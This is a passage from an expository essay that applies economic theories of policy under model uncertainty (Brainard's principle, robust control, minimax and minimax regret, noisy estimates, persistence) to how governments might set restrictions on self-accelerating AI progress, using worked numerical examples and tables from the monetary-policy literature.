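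Hansen and Sargent try this on a small model of an open economy by the economist Laurence Ball, comparing the ordinary best rule for setting interest rates with two robust rules. The ordinary rule does best if Ball's model is correct, but the robust rules do better once the distortions are large enough. Someone with 147 observations would still choose wrongly a quarter of the time between Ball's model and the distorted version that the milder robust rule guards against. Hansen and Sargent conclude that a central bank can reasonably guard against errors of that size, which in Ball's model means changing interest rates more aggressively.

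The same test can set θ in the illustration. Suppose each reading of the excess pace has independent noise with a variance of 1, and the government wants a detection-error probability of 20%. With 25 readings, it should guard against an error of 0.34, which gives a response of 0.67. With 100 readings, the error shrinks to 0.17 and the response to 0.58. With four readings, the error is 0.84 and the response is 0.92, close to cancelling the whole estimated excess.

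Measurements of AI self-acceleration go back only a few years, so this method would lead to a fairly strong response now and a weaker one as the record grows. But the method assumes that more data make the old model more trustworthy. If AI changes how AI research works, measurements from before the change are little help in predicting what happens after it, and a long record could give the government false confidence.

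Giordani and Söderlind note that the method also leaves out learning, since the policymaker chooses a policy without considering how much future observations might reduce the uncertainty. Svensson (2000) says in *Robust Control Made Simple* that it would clearly be better to watch the economy for a while before committing to a rule. Whether that is good advice for AI depends on how much damage could occur during the wait.

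### Doubts with and without names

A government might know which number it is unsure of. For example, it might think a unit of strictness lowers the excess pace by between 0.5 and 1.5. Or it might suspect that its whole account of AI progress is wrong in some way it can't specify. Engineers and economists call the first kind of uncertainty structured and the second unstructured. Minimax can handle both, but the set of models differs.

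With structured doubt, the policymaker states a range for each uncertain parameter and prepares for the worst combination of values. Giordani and Söderlind see this as both a freedom and a burden, because the policymaker can be specific about the uncertainty but also has to be. Hansen and Sargent's approach requires only one extra number, θ, which is convenient when the doubts are vague but a disadvantage when studying one particular error.

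In the illustration, w is a general-purpose error. The opponent can use it to imitate a policy that works less well than expected, but is penalised for w as for any other error of the same size. An opponent who could choose k from a range would face no extra penalty, and the same change in k would move y further the more heavily the government used the policy. Planning for the worst case can then favour restraint, as Barlevy shows with a minimax version of Brainard's model. A government that fears its model is wrong therefore needs to specify where the error might be before it can tell whether to do more or less.

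Many people will have both kinds of doubt. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) describes an investor who doesn't know which of several well-defined models is best and also suspects that all of them are wrong. The investor especially fears that slow growth will last and that fast growth won't. A government could treat competing accounts of AI progress similarly, without assuming that one of them is true.

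### Why plan for the worst at all?

Part of the case for minimax comes from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. There are two urns, each with 100 balls. The first contains 50 red and 50 blue. The second also contains only red and blue balls, but you don't know how many of each. You choose an urn and a colour, and you win if you draw that colour. Most people choose the first urn.

This is hard to explain if people assign probabilities to everything, because then nobody should strictly prefer the first urn. Somebody who thinks the second urn contains fewer than 50 red balls should bet on blue from it, and somebody who thinks it contains more should bet on red from it. Somebody who thinks the colours are equally likely should not care which urn they use.

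In 1989 the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which the preference makes sense. People who satisfy them act as if they judged each option by its worst average result over a set of probability distributions. Suppose you think the second urn could contain anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls. The worst case for a bet on either color is then a 30% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the first urn.

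But people choosing this way doesn't mean that governments should. As Barlevy points out, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the preference is coherent, not that anyone ought to have it. Ellsberg's result also has other possible explanations. And while robust control offers minimax as a general method, the axioms describe how a person treats one set of choices, so they don't guarantee that somebody who plans for the worst in one problem will do so in the next.

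A better argument for governments is the practical one engineers use. Giordani and Söderlind suggest that real economies are too complex for anyone to list every possible model, let alone assign each a probability. This seems at least as true of AI research that speeds itself up.

### Objections to worst-case planning

Sims argues in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* that policymakers shouldn't use minimax as a substitute for judging probabilities. Minimax violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer one option to another however an event turns out, you should also prefer it before you know the outcome. People who violate the principle can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

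Suppose, for example, that you own a ticket that wins 40% of the time. For a small fee, someone offers to swap it for a gamble in which you toss a fair coin, then bet on red from the second urn if it lands heads and on blue if it lands tails. This gamble wins half the time however many red balls there are, so you pay the fee. If the coin lands heads, you hold a bet on red, which in the worst case wins only 30% of the time, so you pay a second fee to get your old ticket back. If it lands tails, you do the same with the bet on blue. Either way, you have paid two fees and hold the ticket you started with.

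A government could make a similar mistake by adopting an AI plan that looks safe as a whole, then paying to abandon it after the next report, whatever the report says. It could avoid this by sticking to its original plan, but then it would sometimes have to carry out a policy that no longer looks best by its own standard. Barlevy replies to Sims that being vulnerable to such bets does not prove irrationality, because people who maximise expected utility are also vulnerable to them under some conditions.

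Sims thinks minimax is useful because, once you have found the minimax policy, you can work out which beliefs would justify it and consider whether you hold them. In the illustration, a response of 0.67 makes sense for somebody who thinks the excess is 1.33. The government should take that estimate seriously if its own experts would find it reasonable, and drop the policy if they would find it absurd. But such beliefs don't always exist. Barlevy notes that no beliefs about the road's location would make the hiker's minimax path the shortest on average.

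Sims also objected to researchers' choice of which errors to study. The early papers on robust monetary policy carefully examined small errors in the coefficients of one model but ignored two questions he thought mattered more: whether inflation affects output in the long run, and whether deflation could spiral out of the central bank's control. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, quotes a similar warning from Levin and Williams, who wrote in 2003 that robustness around a single model may be "somewhat illusory" because policymakers face much greater uncertainty.

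The illustration in this section has the same weakness. It leaves out whether acceleration compounds and whether its damage could be undone, and no value of θ makes up for that. Both questions are probably more important than whether the excess is 1 or 1.33.

Svensson worries that very unlikely models can determine the policy. In Svensson's example, a central bank knows only a range for how persistent inflation is and a range for how strongly its policy affects inflation. The worst case is always at the limits of both ranges, combining either the most persistent inflation with the weakest effect or the least persistent inflation with the strongest effect. The assumed limits therefore matter a great deal, even if hardly anyone believes that the truth lies there.

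For example, suppose the government thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the excess is 4, and splits the remaining probability evenly between 0 and 2. Minimising the average loss gives a response of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 it would give for equal odds of 0 and 2. Minimax gives 2, and would still give 2 if the chance of 4 were one in a million.

Barlevy answers that policymakers use minimax because they can't assign probabilities, so they can't say that the worst model is unlikely. A policy that is best in the worst case is also usually close to the best in similar cases. This answer works for a government that has no idea of the odds, but most governments could say that some possibilities are remote, even if they couldn't put a number on them. Plain minimax ignores that knowledge. Detection-error probabilities recover some of it by excluding models that the data would easily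 reject. Giordani and Söderlind think this is usually enough to make the planner look "cautious rather than foolish", but this method can't exclude models that are implausible for reasons that don't show up in the data.

When the probabilities are unknown, the economist Charles Manski finds no compelling reason either to use the worst-case rule or to avoid it, and calls its appeal "a personal rather than normative matter". Barlevy agrees and leaves the choice to the policymaker's taste. That is less satisfying for AI policy, where ministers would be choosing for people whose tastes differ, but it means two governments with the same evidence could disagree about how strict to be without either being mistaken.

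### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage argued that minimax is too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret instead, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the loss from the chosen policy minus the loss from the policy that would have been best if one had known the truth.

In the earlier example, x is 0 or 2 and k and λ are 1. If x is 0, the best policy is to do nothing, which gives a loss of 0, so the regret is 2r². If x is 2, the best policy gives a loss of 2, so the regret is 2(1 − r)². The two regrets are equal at r = 0.5, where both are 0.5. Minimax regret therefore gives half the strictness of minimax, which happens to match the answer for even odds, although minimax regret requires no odds.

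Minimax and minimax regret differ because minimax counts losses that nobody could have prevented. If x is 2, the government loses at least 2 whatever it does, so the bad case dominates the decision. Minimax regret counts only the avoidable part of the loss, so needless strictness in the harmless case matters as much as insufficient strictness in the bad one. The difference could be large for AI. A disaster that restrictions would hardly affect can dominate a minimax calculation but has little influence under minimax regret, because no available policy would have done much better.

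Minimax regret still depends on the most extreme value the government considers possible. If the government can't rule out x = 4, the response doubles from 0.5 to 1. Economists have also used the rule less in this field. When Barlevy wrote in 2010, they had used it to choose treatments for groups of people who respond differently, but not to set macroeconomic policy. In the lost hiker puzzle, the two rules agree because the best possible walk is one mile wherever the road is.

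### One response, adjusted in opposite directions

Vansteenberghe, surveying seventy years of monetary policy rules, observes that Brainard's principle and robust control both start from the response that would be best under certainty. Brainard's principle weakens that response and robust control strengthens it, but neither reverses its direction. Which adjustment a study finds depends on what it holds fixed and how it describes the uncertainty.

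The examples so far fit this description. Doubt about the policy effect lowered the response from 0.5 under certainty to 0.33, and fear of an additive error raised it to 0.67, but both responses still include some restriction.

Both formulas also leave a certainty response of zero at zero. If the government's best estimate is that there is no excess (x = 0), they give r = 0, however large σ² is or however low θ is. To justify restricting AI anyway, the government would need an asymmetry in the problem, such as the covariance in the previous section. Under minimax, a list of possible values that extends further in the dangerous direction would also justify restriction. So would a loss function that treats progress that is too fast as worse than progress that is too slow.

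## When worst-case planning also calls for restraint

Minimax made the response stronger in the earlier examples because the government feared that the problem was bigger than its best estimate. A government can also fear that its policy will do too much, in which case minimax makes the response weaker. Barlevy shows this with Brainard's own model, changing only what the policymaker knows about the policy's effect.

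### Brainard's model without probabilities

As before, y = x − (k + ε)r, and we start with λ = 0. We can leave out u because it adds the same amount to the expected loss under every policy. The government no longer knows the variance of ε, only that ε lies between a negative number a and a positive number b. We assume for now that k + a is above zero, so the policy is sure to lower y.

For any given r, the loss (x − (k + ε)r)² is a U-shaped function of ε, so it is largest at one end of the range. At the weak end the policy leaves y too high, and at the strong end it pushes y too low. If one of these losses is larger than the other, the government can shrink it by adjusting r slightly. The best r therefore makes them equal:

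x − (k + a)r = (k + b)r − x

and so

r = x / (k + (a + b)/2)

The denominator is the midpoint of the range of possible effects, so the government should act as though that midpoint were the true effect. Barlevy notes that this resembles what central banks mean by balancing risks.

Let k be 1. If the error lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the midpoint of the policy's possible strength is 1, and the best response is x, the same as under certainty. The target variable ends up at 0.5x if the policy is as weak as possible and at −0.5x if it is as strong as possible, and the loss is 0.25x² either way. If the error lies between −0.5 and 1.5, the midpoint rises to 1.5 and the best response falls to 0.67x. The target variable then ends up at 0.67x or −0.67x in the two extreme cases, with a loss of 0.44x² in each. A government that kept r = x would risk a loss of up to 2.25x².

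If the range is lopsided the other way, with an error between −0.75 and 0.25, the main danger is a policy that is too weak, and the response rises to 1.33x.

Brainard's formula weakens the response even when the policy's effect is as likely to be weaker than expected as stronger. Minimax, with λ at zero, does so only if the range of possible effects extends further upwards than downwards. Barlevy expects ranges based on past data to be roughly symmetric if the noise in the data is symmetric, but there is little past data on new AI restrictions. A government might be confident that a licensing rule would slow AI at least slightly, yet have no good upper limit on how much research the rule would stop, and minimax would then favour restraint.

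A direct cost of acting changes the answer again. Suppose that x and λ are both 1 and the policy effect lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The worst case is now a weak policy, because the government bears the cost of strictness and most of the problem remains. The best response is 0.4, below the certainty response of 0.5. But if λ is only 0.1, the best response is 1, above the certainty response of 0.91, because the government can make up for a weak policy by using more of it at little cost. The same planning rule and the same uncertain quantity can therefore lead to weaker or stronger action, depending on how much the restrictions cost.

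### When the policy might do the opposite

Now suppose a is below −k, so the government can't rule out that restrictions would raise the excess pace, for example by moving development to places with weaker safeguards. With λ back at zero, doing nothing gives a loss of exactly x². Any positive r gives a larger loss if the effect is negative, and any negative r gives a larger loss if it is positive. The minimax response is therefore r = 0.

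The switch to inaction is abrupt. If the effect lies between 0.01 and 1.99, minimax gives r = x. If it lies between −0.01 and 2.01, minimax gives r = 0. A government that used Brainard's formula and considered every value in the range equally likely would choose about 0.75x in both cases.

Barlevy thinks this counts against the method and sees "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in it. In the range from −0.01 to 2.01, doing nothing lowers the worst-case loss by only 2%, from 1.02x² to x², but the government gives up the chance to remove the whole problem if the effect is close to 1. A strict minimax planner would have to abandon restrictions on AI if an opponent showed that they might backfire even very slightly.

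The jump disappears if strictness has a direct cost. With x and λ at 1 and the highest possible effect at 1.5, the minimax response is 0.4 when the lowest possible effect is 0.5, 0.24 when it is 0.25 and 0.1 when it is 0.1. The response reaches zero only when the lowest possible effect reaches zero. A slight risk of backfiring then changes the response only slightly, because the government was already doing very little.

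### What noisy estimates add

Barlevy's policymaker has a range for the policy effect and learns nothing more before acting. A real government would usually have some estimate, however poor. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, study a policymaker who has noisy estimates of what each instrument does to each target and knows how noisy they are. The loss is again the sum of squared misses, with no direct penalty for using the instruments. For each possible set of true effects, they judge a rule by its expected loss over the errors in the estimates.

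The plug-in rule treats the estimates as exact. With one target, one instrument and x = 1, it sets r to 1 divided by the estimated effect, so an estimate of 0.01 gives r = 100. Such extreme responses make the expected loss infinite for any true effect other than zero, even if the noise is small. When the true effect equals the standard error of the estimate, the plug-in rule has a 31% chance of doing worse than doing nothing.

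Montiel Olea and colleagues compare it with a cautious rule, which is Brainard's formula with the estimate in place of the average effect:

r = estimate / (estimate² + variance of the estimate)

If the standard error is 1, an estimate of 0.01 now gives r = 0.01, and no estimate gives an r above 0.5.

With one target, the cautious rule never has a higher expected loss than doing nothing, even though the government doesn't know whether the policy helps or harms. The estimate is likely to have the wrong sign only if the true effect is small compared with the noise, and then a mistaken policy does little damage. So a government that can measure the effect, even badly, need not choose inaction as Barlevy's planner does.

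### Why several targets bring inaction back

This result fails when a policy has two or more targets. The same variable at two dates counts as two targets, so most real policies have several.

Suppose the excess pace is 1 this year and 1 next year. Each unit of strictness lowers it by 1 this year but raises it by 1 next year, when developers use the chips they have stockpiled. Tightening the rules by 0.5 (r = 0.5) leaves misses of 0.5 and 1.5, for a loss of 2.5, compared with 2 for doing nothing. Loosening the rules by 0.5 also gives a loss of 2.5, with the two years' misses swapped.

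If the true effects are like this, any rule that ever acts has an expected loss above 2, while doing nothing has a loss of exactly 2 whatever the effects are. Doing nothing is therefore the only minimax rule. With a single target, a policy is useless only if its effect is zero, and using it then does no harm, so the cautious rule could tie with inaction in the worst case. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that to escape this result, a policymaker would need quite detailed knowledge of the effects, enough to rule out every combination close to the useless ones.

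Minimax regret, which counts only avoidable losses, supports some action when there is only one instrument. But with at least two targets and two instruments, doing nothing is again the only rule that minimises the largest regret.

To see why, suppose two restrictions have almost the same effects. A unit of restriction A lowers the excess by 1 this year and raises it by 1 next year. A unit of restriction B lowers it by 1.01 this year and raises it by 0.99 next year. A government that knew this could tighten B and loosen A by 100 units each, which would lower the excess by 1 in both years and bring the loss to zero. With noisy estimates, no government could detect such a small difference. If B's advantage were instead a disadvantage of the same size, the same policy would raise the excess to 2 in both years, for a loss of 8. No rule can capture the gain without risking losses of this kind,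 so none can guarantee a regret below 2, the regret from doing nothing.

This is a weaker argument for inaction than the minimax one because it compares the government with an all-knowing rival that can use its instruments in any amount. A real government can't tighten one restriction by 100 units while loosening another by as much. If the rival couldn't either, there would be much less to regret.

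### Why they still recommend acting

Montiel Olea and colleagues conclude that worst-case loss or regret can't be the only criterion for choosing a rule, and they recommend the cautious rule. Doing nothing means ignoring the estimates even when they are precise and show that the policy works.

With one instrument and several equally important targets, the cautious rule multiplies the plug-in response by

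sum of squared estimated effects / (sum of squared estimated effects + sum of their variances)

This fraction is always below 1. If a response would be better than doing nothing, a scaled-down version of it would be too, so the cautious rule is never more likely than the plug-in rule to make matters worse.

In the worst case, the rule's expected loss is 10.4% higher than the loss from doing nothing. This figure comes from a numerical search and holds for one instrument and any number of targets above one, if the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a looser limit of 16.9%. In the best case, when the policy moves every target in the right direction and the estimates are precise, the rule removes nearly all of the loss. Risking a loss about a tenth larger for that chance seems worthwhile unless a government cares only about the worst case.

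The guarantee is weaker when policy instruments are combined. With two instruments, the extra loss is proven to be at most 87%, although the true worst case may be lower.

The guarantee also assumes that the estimates are right on average. With one target and one instrument, even a tiny possible bias makes doing nothing the only minimax rule again. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to prefer a noisy but unbiased estimate to a precise one that may be biased. For AI, this advice would favour a small trial of a restriction over a large body of forecasts from companies with a stake in the outcome.

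They apply the rules to American monetary policy, following an earlier analysis by the economists Barnichon and Mesters. The 40 targets are inflation and unemployment in each of 20 quarters, and the instrument is a one-off change in the interest rate. The cautious response is 71% of the plug-in response. Brainard's formula for a single target gives the same fraction at a t-statistic of about 1.55. Estimates of how restrictions affect AI progress are likely to be noisier, which would call for shrinking the response further.

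Montiel Olea and colleagues tested the rules on 10,000 simulated histories of an economy in which they knew the true effects. The cautious rule had the smaller loss in only 49.8% of them, so in a typical history it made little difference. But in the worst 1% of histories, the plug-in rule's extra losses could be several times the loss from doing nothing. On average, the cautious rule reduced the central bank's loss by as much as avoiding a gap of 0.47 percentage points in inflation or unemployment for five years.

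### Central banks that fear the wrong timing

The models so far have no lags, but monetary policy takes time to work, and restrictions on AI probably would too. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen examined whether fear of a wrong model could explain why the Federal Reserve moves interest rates much less than is optimal in most models. They estimated a small model of the American economy and calculated interest-rate rules that guard against different kinds of error.

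The table shows how far the interest rate eventually moves, in percentage points, when inflation or output is one percentage point above its normal level. It covers a central bank that cares more about output than about inflation.

| What the central bank fears | Response to inflation | Response to output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it trusts the model) | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| Errors of an unspecified kind | 8.0 | 7.8 |
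| Wrong lags anywhere in the model | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Wrong lags in how output persists | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| The Federal Reserve's estimated behaviour | 2.6 | 0.8 |

A central bank that plans for unspecified errors in its model responds more strongly to inflation but less strongly to output. If it cares more about inflation, it responds more strongly to both. If it plans for errors in the model's lags, it responds much less strongly to both, and its response to inflation is close to the Federal Reserve's actual response. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen conclude that general doubts tend to favour forceful policy, while specific doubts tend to favour restraint. They also find that one-time shifts in the model's parameters favour restraint, although their abstract reports the opposite.

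Doubts about timing can favour restraint. Suppose the excess pace of AI progress carries over fully from one quarter to the next, and each quarter the government imposes restrictions meant to remove all of it. If they take effect by the next quarter, the excess disappears. If they take one quarter longer than the government expects, the excess goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats that cycle forever, because the government keeps reacting to a problem that earlier restrictions are about to solve. If the government tries to remove only half of the excess each quarter, with the same delay, the sequence is 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.13, and the swings die out.

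The comparison in the table isn't entirely fair, however, because the rules were chosen for different goals. For unspecified errors, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen chose the rule that limits the central bank's losses, but for wrong lags they chose the rule that keeps the economy stable under the largest possible errors, however poorly it performs in normal times. Some of the restraint may come from this change of goal. The rule that guards against wrong lags everywhere also produces a much higher loss if the model is right, 13.6 compared with 3.8 for the ordinary best rule.

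### Central banks that fear persistent shocks

The central bank in *Robust Control with Commitment* (Dennis, 2006) worries instead that its model is somewhat wrong, in the general way that Hansen and Sargent describe. The model is a standard one in which firms change their prices only occasionally. The most harmful errors are on the supply side. The bank mainly fears that shocks last longer than the model implies, especially shocks that lead firms to raise their prices relative to their costs. Such shocks force it to choose between higher inflation and lower consumption.

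After a shock of this kind, the fearful bank changes interest rates less aggressively than a bank that trusts its model. This is surprising, because a longer-lasting problem would seem to need a stronger response. The explanation is probably that the bank can commit to future policy. In its worst case, it promises a gradual but sustained rise in interest rates, and firms that believe the promise factor it into the prices they set today.

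Dennis also considers a bank that fears errors in the expectations of firms and households. In the same model, robustness then makes no difference, because the bank can design promises that fully protect the economy from those errors. In a second model, where wages are also slow to adjust, the fear mostly affects what the bank promises about the future.

Some of the aggressive responses found in this literature came from a mistaken method. In 2003, Hansen and Sargent proposed a way to calculate what happens when the bank fears its model is wrong but the model is right. Their method gives incorrect results for models in which people look ahead. For the price shock, it gives an aggressive response, while the correct method gives a restrained one. Hansen and Sargent changed their approach after Dennis told them of the problem.

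If AI developers believed a government's promises, a modest rule they expected to last might slow their investment more than a harsh rule they expected the next government to repeal.

### When the unknown does not stay fixed

The cautious rule calls for stronger action as evidence accumulates, because the variance of the estimate shrinks. Like the detection-error method, it therefore gives a government false confidence if the quantity being estimated changes.

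Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in finance in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*. They trained neural networks to protect a bank against changes in share prices when it doesn't know how volatile the shares are. A common way to make such a network robust is to draw the volatility at random for each simulated history and keep it fixed throughout. The network acts cautiously at first, then infers the volatility and specialises in it. When the volatility suddenly changes, the network is slow to adapt.

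The proposed alternative gives the volatility a 1% chance of changing at every step of the simulation, so the network never learns to treat it as certain. This reduced the measure of risk from 16.4 to 14.9 in the test where it helped most, and raised it from 5.4 to 5.9 in the test where it did most harm. The two kinds of network performed almost identically on ordinary simulated histories, so an average score would have hidden the weakness.

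Mueller and colleagues then tested the networks on share prices of large American companies from 2016 to 2025, for ten types of financial contract. Networks trained to expect change had the lowest risk for six contracts, and the differences for the other four were small. In the periods when volatility changed most, a simple formula that gives more weight to recent prices beat the networks trained on fixed volatility for five of the ten contracts.

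Their networks minimise average losses with extra weight on bad outcomes, which is less extreme than minimax. But a minimax or regret rule would probably have the same weakness if it were updated on the assumption that the unknown is fixed, because old evidence would then count as much as new. Suppose a government has 40 monthly readings that put the excess pace at 1, and then the excess jumps to 3. Ten months later, the average of all its readings is 1.4. With k and λ both at 1, a government using that average would set r at 0.7, whereas the certainty response to an excess of 3 is 1.5.

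A government could give more weight to recent data, but it would then have fewer useful observations and a noisier estimate. If the policy's effect is what changes over time, that noise is a reason to keep some restraint even after years of experience.

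## When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

A government can know exactly what its restrictions do and still not know how long a burst of fast AI progress will last. Thomas Sargent studied the monetary version of this problem in 1999 and found that a central bank should adjust interest rates more strongly if shocks might last longer than its model implies.

### How long the problem lasts

Barlevy explains the result with a small model. The policy effect k is 1, strictness has no direct cost, and a share ρ (rho) of each year's disturbance carries over to the next:

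this year's x = ρ × last year's x + a new disturbance

The government has to act before it sees this year's x, so it sets r = a × last year's x. It chooses the coefficient a once and keeps it. If it knew the persistence ρ, it would set a = ρ and cancel the predictable part of x.

Suppose a disturbance of 1 arrives and no others follow. A year later ρ of it is left, the government cancels a, and the miss is ρ − a. The following year's miss is ρ times as large, and so on. Adding up the squares of these misses gives

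(ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²)

Now let ρ be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. If the government responds as though ρ were 0.7, the midpoint, its first miss is 0.2 in size whether ρ is 0.5 or 0.9. But at 0.9, the government responds too weakly to a problem that lasts for years, and the misses add up to a loss of 0.21. At 0.5, it responds too strongly to a problem that soon disappears, and the loss is only 0.05.

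| How the government chooses | Response (a) | Loss if ρ is 0.5 | Loss if ρ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Average loss, all values in the range equally likely | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Minimax | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average loss, even odds on 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Every planner who takes the uncertainty into account responds more strongly than the midpoint would call for. With even odds on the two extremes, the average-case planner, who minimises the average loss, is stricter than the minimax planner, who minimises the worst loss. The average-case planner gives the longer-lasting problem about four times the weight of the shorter one, because the same initial miss causes about four times the loss. The minimax planner makes the two losses equal, which takes a ratio of only about two to one between the misses because losses grow with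 the square of the miss. If all values in the range are equally likely, the minimax planner is stricter.

The extra strictness depends on the government being unable to change a. In the example, the government could learn from one year's observation how much of the disturbance had carried over, and cancel the rest. Only the first miss would then matter, and with even odds the best first response would be 0.7, as certainty equivalence implies. Real data are noisier, so learning would take longer. Barlevy ruled out learning because Sargent had. Sargent's set of alternatives was also less simple than a range centred on the best estimate, so the strength of his result partly reflects which alternatives he assumed the central bank would guard against.

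Economists have found the same effect when minimising average losses. Giannoni (2006), in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, notes that most such studies support Brainard's attenuation but cites Ulf Söderström's 2002 work as an exception. In that work, uncertainty about the persistence of inflation leads the central bank to respond more aggressively to shocks.

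Schnabel made this argument to central bankers in 2022 at Jackson Hole, the Federal Reserve's annual symposium in Wyoming. She said that Brainard's principle no longer holds when nobody knows how persistent inflation is, and that most of them had underestimated its persistence over the previous year and a half. About 20 years earlier, at the same symposium, the economist Carl Walsh had recommended that central banks assume inflation is persistent, because underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it. Schnabel thought that harm had since grown because economies had become less sensitive to interest rates, so a central bank that let high inflation become entrenched would need a deeper downturn to remove it.

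A government that expects its influence over AI developers to weaken could make the same argument for acting early. But Schnabel spoke after inflation had been high for more than a year. Walsh's advice is much more harmful if a government follows it after every promising benchmark result.

### When AI progress feeds on itself

AI self-acceleration behaves like high persistence, because a burst of fast progress leads to more fast progress the next year, even if the original cause has gone. If each unit of excess pace leads to 0.9 units a year later, the burst fades slowly, but if it leads to more than one, the burst grows.

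Barlevy's formula can't describe a burst that grows. The minimax response rises from 0.77 to 0.92 as the top of the range for ρ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. But at a ρ of 1 or more, a problem never fades, and any response other than exactly ρ leaves a miss every year forever, so the total loss is infinite. If the range contains several such values, every response has an infinite worst-case loss, and the formula can't rank them.

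The formula also leaves out something that restrictions on AI could do. In Barlevy's model, policy cancels the effect of the disturbance but leaves the disturbance itself alone, as an umbrella does with rain. Restrictions that slow AI progress this year would also leave weaker AI systems to do next year's research. To include this, let the carry-over come from the excess pace that is left after the government has acted:

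next year's y = ρ × this year's y − r + a new disturbance

If the government sets r = a × this year's y, next year's excess is (ρ − a) times this year's, plus any new excess. With no direct penalty for acting and ρ equal to either 0.5 or 0.9, the best response is now 0.7 for both kinds of planner. A response that is 0.2 too weak does as much damage as one that is 0.2 too strong, because the remaining excess shrinks at the same rate in both cases. The extra strictness in Barlevy's model therefore came from a problem that outlasts the policy.

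Uncertainty again calls for a stronger response when acting has a direct cost. With λ = 1, a government that knew ρ to be 0.7 would choose a response of 0.39 to minimise its average yearly loss over the long run. If it thought 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely, it would choose 0.43, and under minimax it would choose 0.54. The cost already makes the response weaker than full cancellation, so the greater danger is now that persistence turns out to be high.

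This version also works when ρ is above 1, provided the government responds strongly enough. Suppose ρ is 1.2. A response of 0.1 leaves an excess that grows by 10% a year, while a response of 0.3 makes it shrink by 10% a year. The border between growth and shrinkage is 0.2, and near it a small difference in strictness determines whether the excess disappears or keeps growing. A response above 2.2 also fails, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. Someone who thinks ρ could exceed 1 therefore has a strong reason to stay well above the lower border, even if the stronger response has considerable drawbacks.

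### An unknown trade-off between two goals

Central banks usually care about output as well as inflation, and lowering inflation often means losing some output. Giannoni argued in 2002 that a bank unsure of the terms of this trade-off should act more aggressively. In Barlevy's simplified version, a shock raises inflation by 1, and each unit of output the bank gives up lowers inflation by s. The bank's loss is the squared gap between inflation and its target plus the squared gap between output and its target.

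If s is known to be 1, the bank gives up 0.5 units of output and leaves inflation 0.5 too high. Now suppose the bank only knows that s is between 0.5 and 1.5, and has to choose inflation before finding out. The worst case is 0.5, when giving up a unit of output lowers inflation the least. The minimax bank acts as though s were 0.5 and lets inflation run 0.8 too high, so it loses at most 0.4 units of output. If it had still aimed for inflation only 0.5 too high, it could have lost a whole unit.

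This bank stabilises output more aggressively and inflation less aggressively, so whether its response counts as stronger depends on the goal. For AI, the two goals could be keeping the pace of progress manageable and keeping the benefits of AI. The earlier minimax example with an uncertain policy effect and a direct cost is such a case. There, the government reduced its restrictions from 0.5 to 0.4. An economist could call that aggressive protection of AI's benefits, but most people would call it weaker regulation.

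The worst case is different in Giannoni's full model, where the bank cares about inflation, output and the stability of interest rates. The bank doesn't know how sensitive output is to interest rates or how sensitive inflation is to output, and in the worst case, both are as sensitive as the evidence allows. Giannoni finds that the bank should then respond about 2.2 times as strongly to inflation as it would at the central estimates, and about 1.7 times as strongly to changes in the gap between actual and desirable output. It should also let past interest rates influence the current one more.

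The central bank in Barlevy's version guards against inflation responding too little to output, while the one in Giannoni's model guards against it responding too much, because the shock enters the two models differently. In Barlevy's, the shock hits inflation directly, so a high sensitivity makes policy more powerful without making the problem bigger. In Giannoni's, a high sensitivity magnifies both the shock and the bank's ability to offset it. The worst case is therefore a large shock that policy can strongly offset, which gives the bank a good reason to respond more strongly.

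The earlier example of growth in computing power has this structure. If λ is 1 and each unit of growth adds between 0.5 and 1.5 to the excess pace, minimax gives a response of 0.69, which is above the certainty response of 0.5. When only the policy's effect varied over that range, minimax gave 0.4.

Even in Giannoni's model, uncertainty can call for a weaker response. Some supply shocks, such as changes in productivity, alter how much the economy ought to produce, while others, such as firms wanting higher markups, raise prices without changing that amount. If the central bank knows that at least 70% of supply shocks are of the first kind, the worst case becomes an economy in which interest rates have little effect on output. The robust rule then responds about 9% less to inflation and 29% less to changes in the output gap than the ordinary rule.

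How much the robust rule helps depends on how wide the ranges are. With ranges based on 95% confidence intervals, Giannoni finds that it does only slightly better than the ordinary rule near the worst case. It makes inflation steadier but output and interest rates less steady. With much wider ranges, it has far lower losses than the ordinary rule even in cases not especially close to the worst one, and only slightly higher losses at the central estimates.

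Wide ranges are hard to avoid, even in monetary policy. Vansteenberghe reports that seventy years of work on the link between inflation and economic activity have left "a range rather than a point". The link is hard to measure partly because a central bank that does its job well keeps inflation steady, which leaves few movements to measure it from. A government that successfully restrained AI progress would find it equally hard to show afterwards how much its restrictions had achieved.

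### Which model errors produce the forceful rules

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, tested how general these results are by comparing many kinds of error in a two-equation model of the American economy. In the model, inflation depends on its own past and on the output gap, and the output gap depends on its own past and on the interest rate minus inflation. The table shows by how many percentage points the bank raises the interest rate when inflation or the output gap is one percentage point higher.

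| Errors the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Any mixture of bad shocks and model errors | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Model errors that can change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| The same, but only in how output and inflation affect each other and how interest rates affect output | 3.0 | 1.7 |

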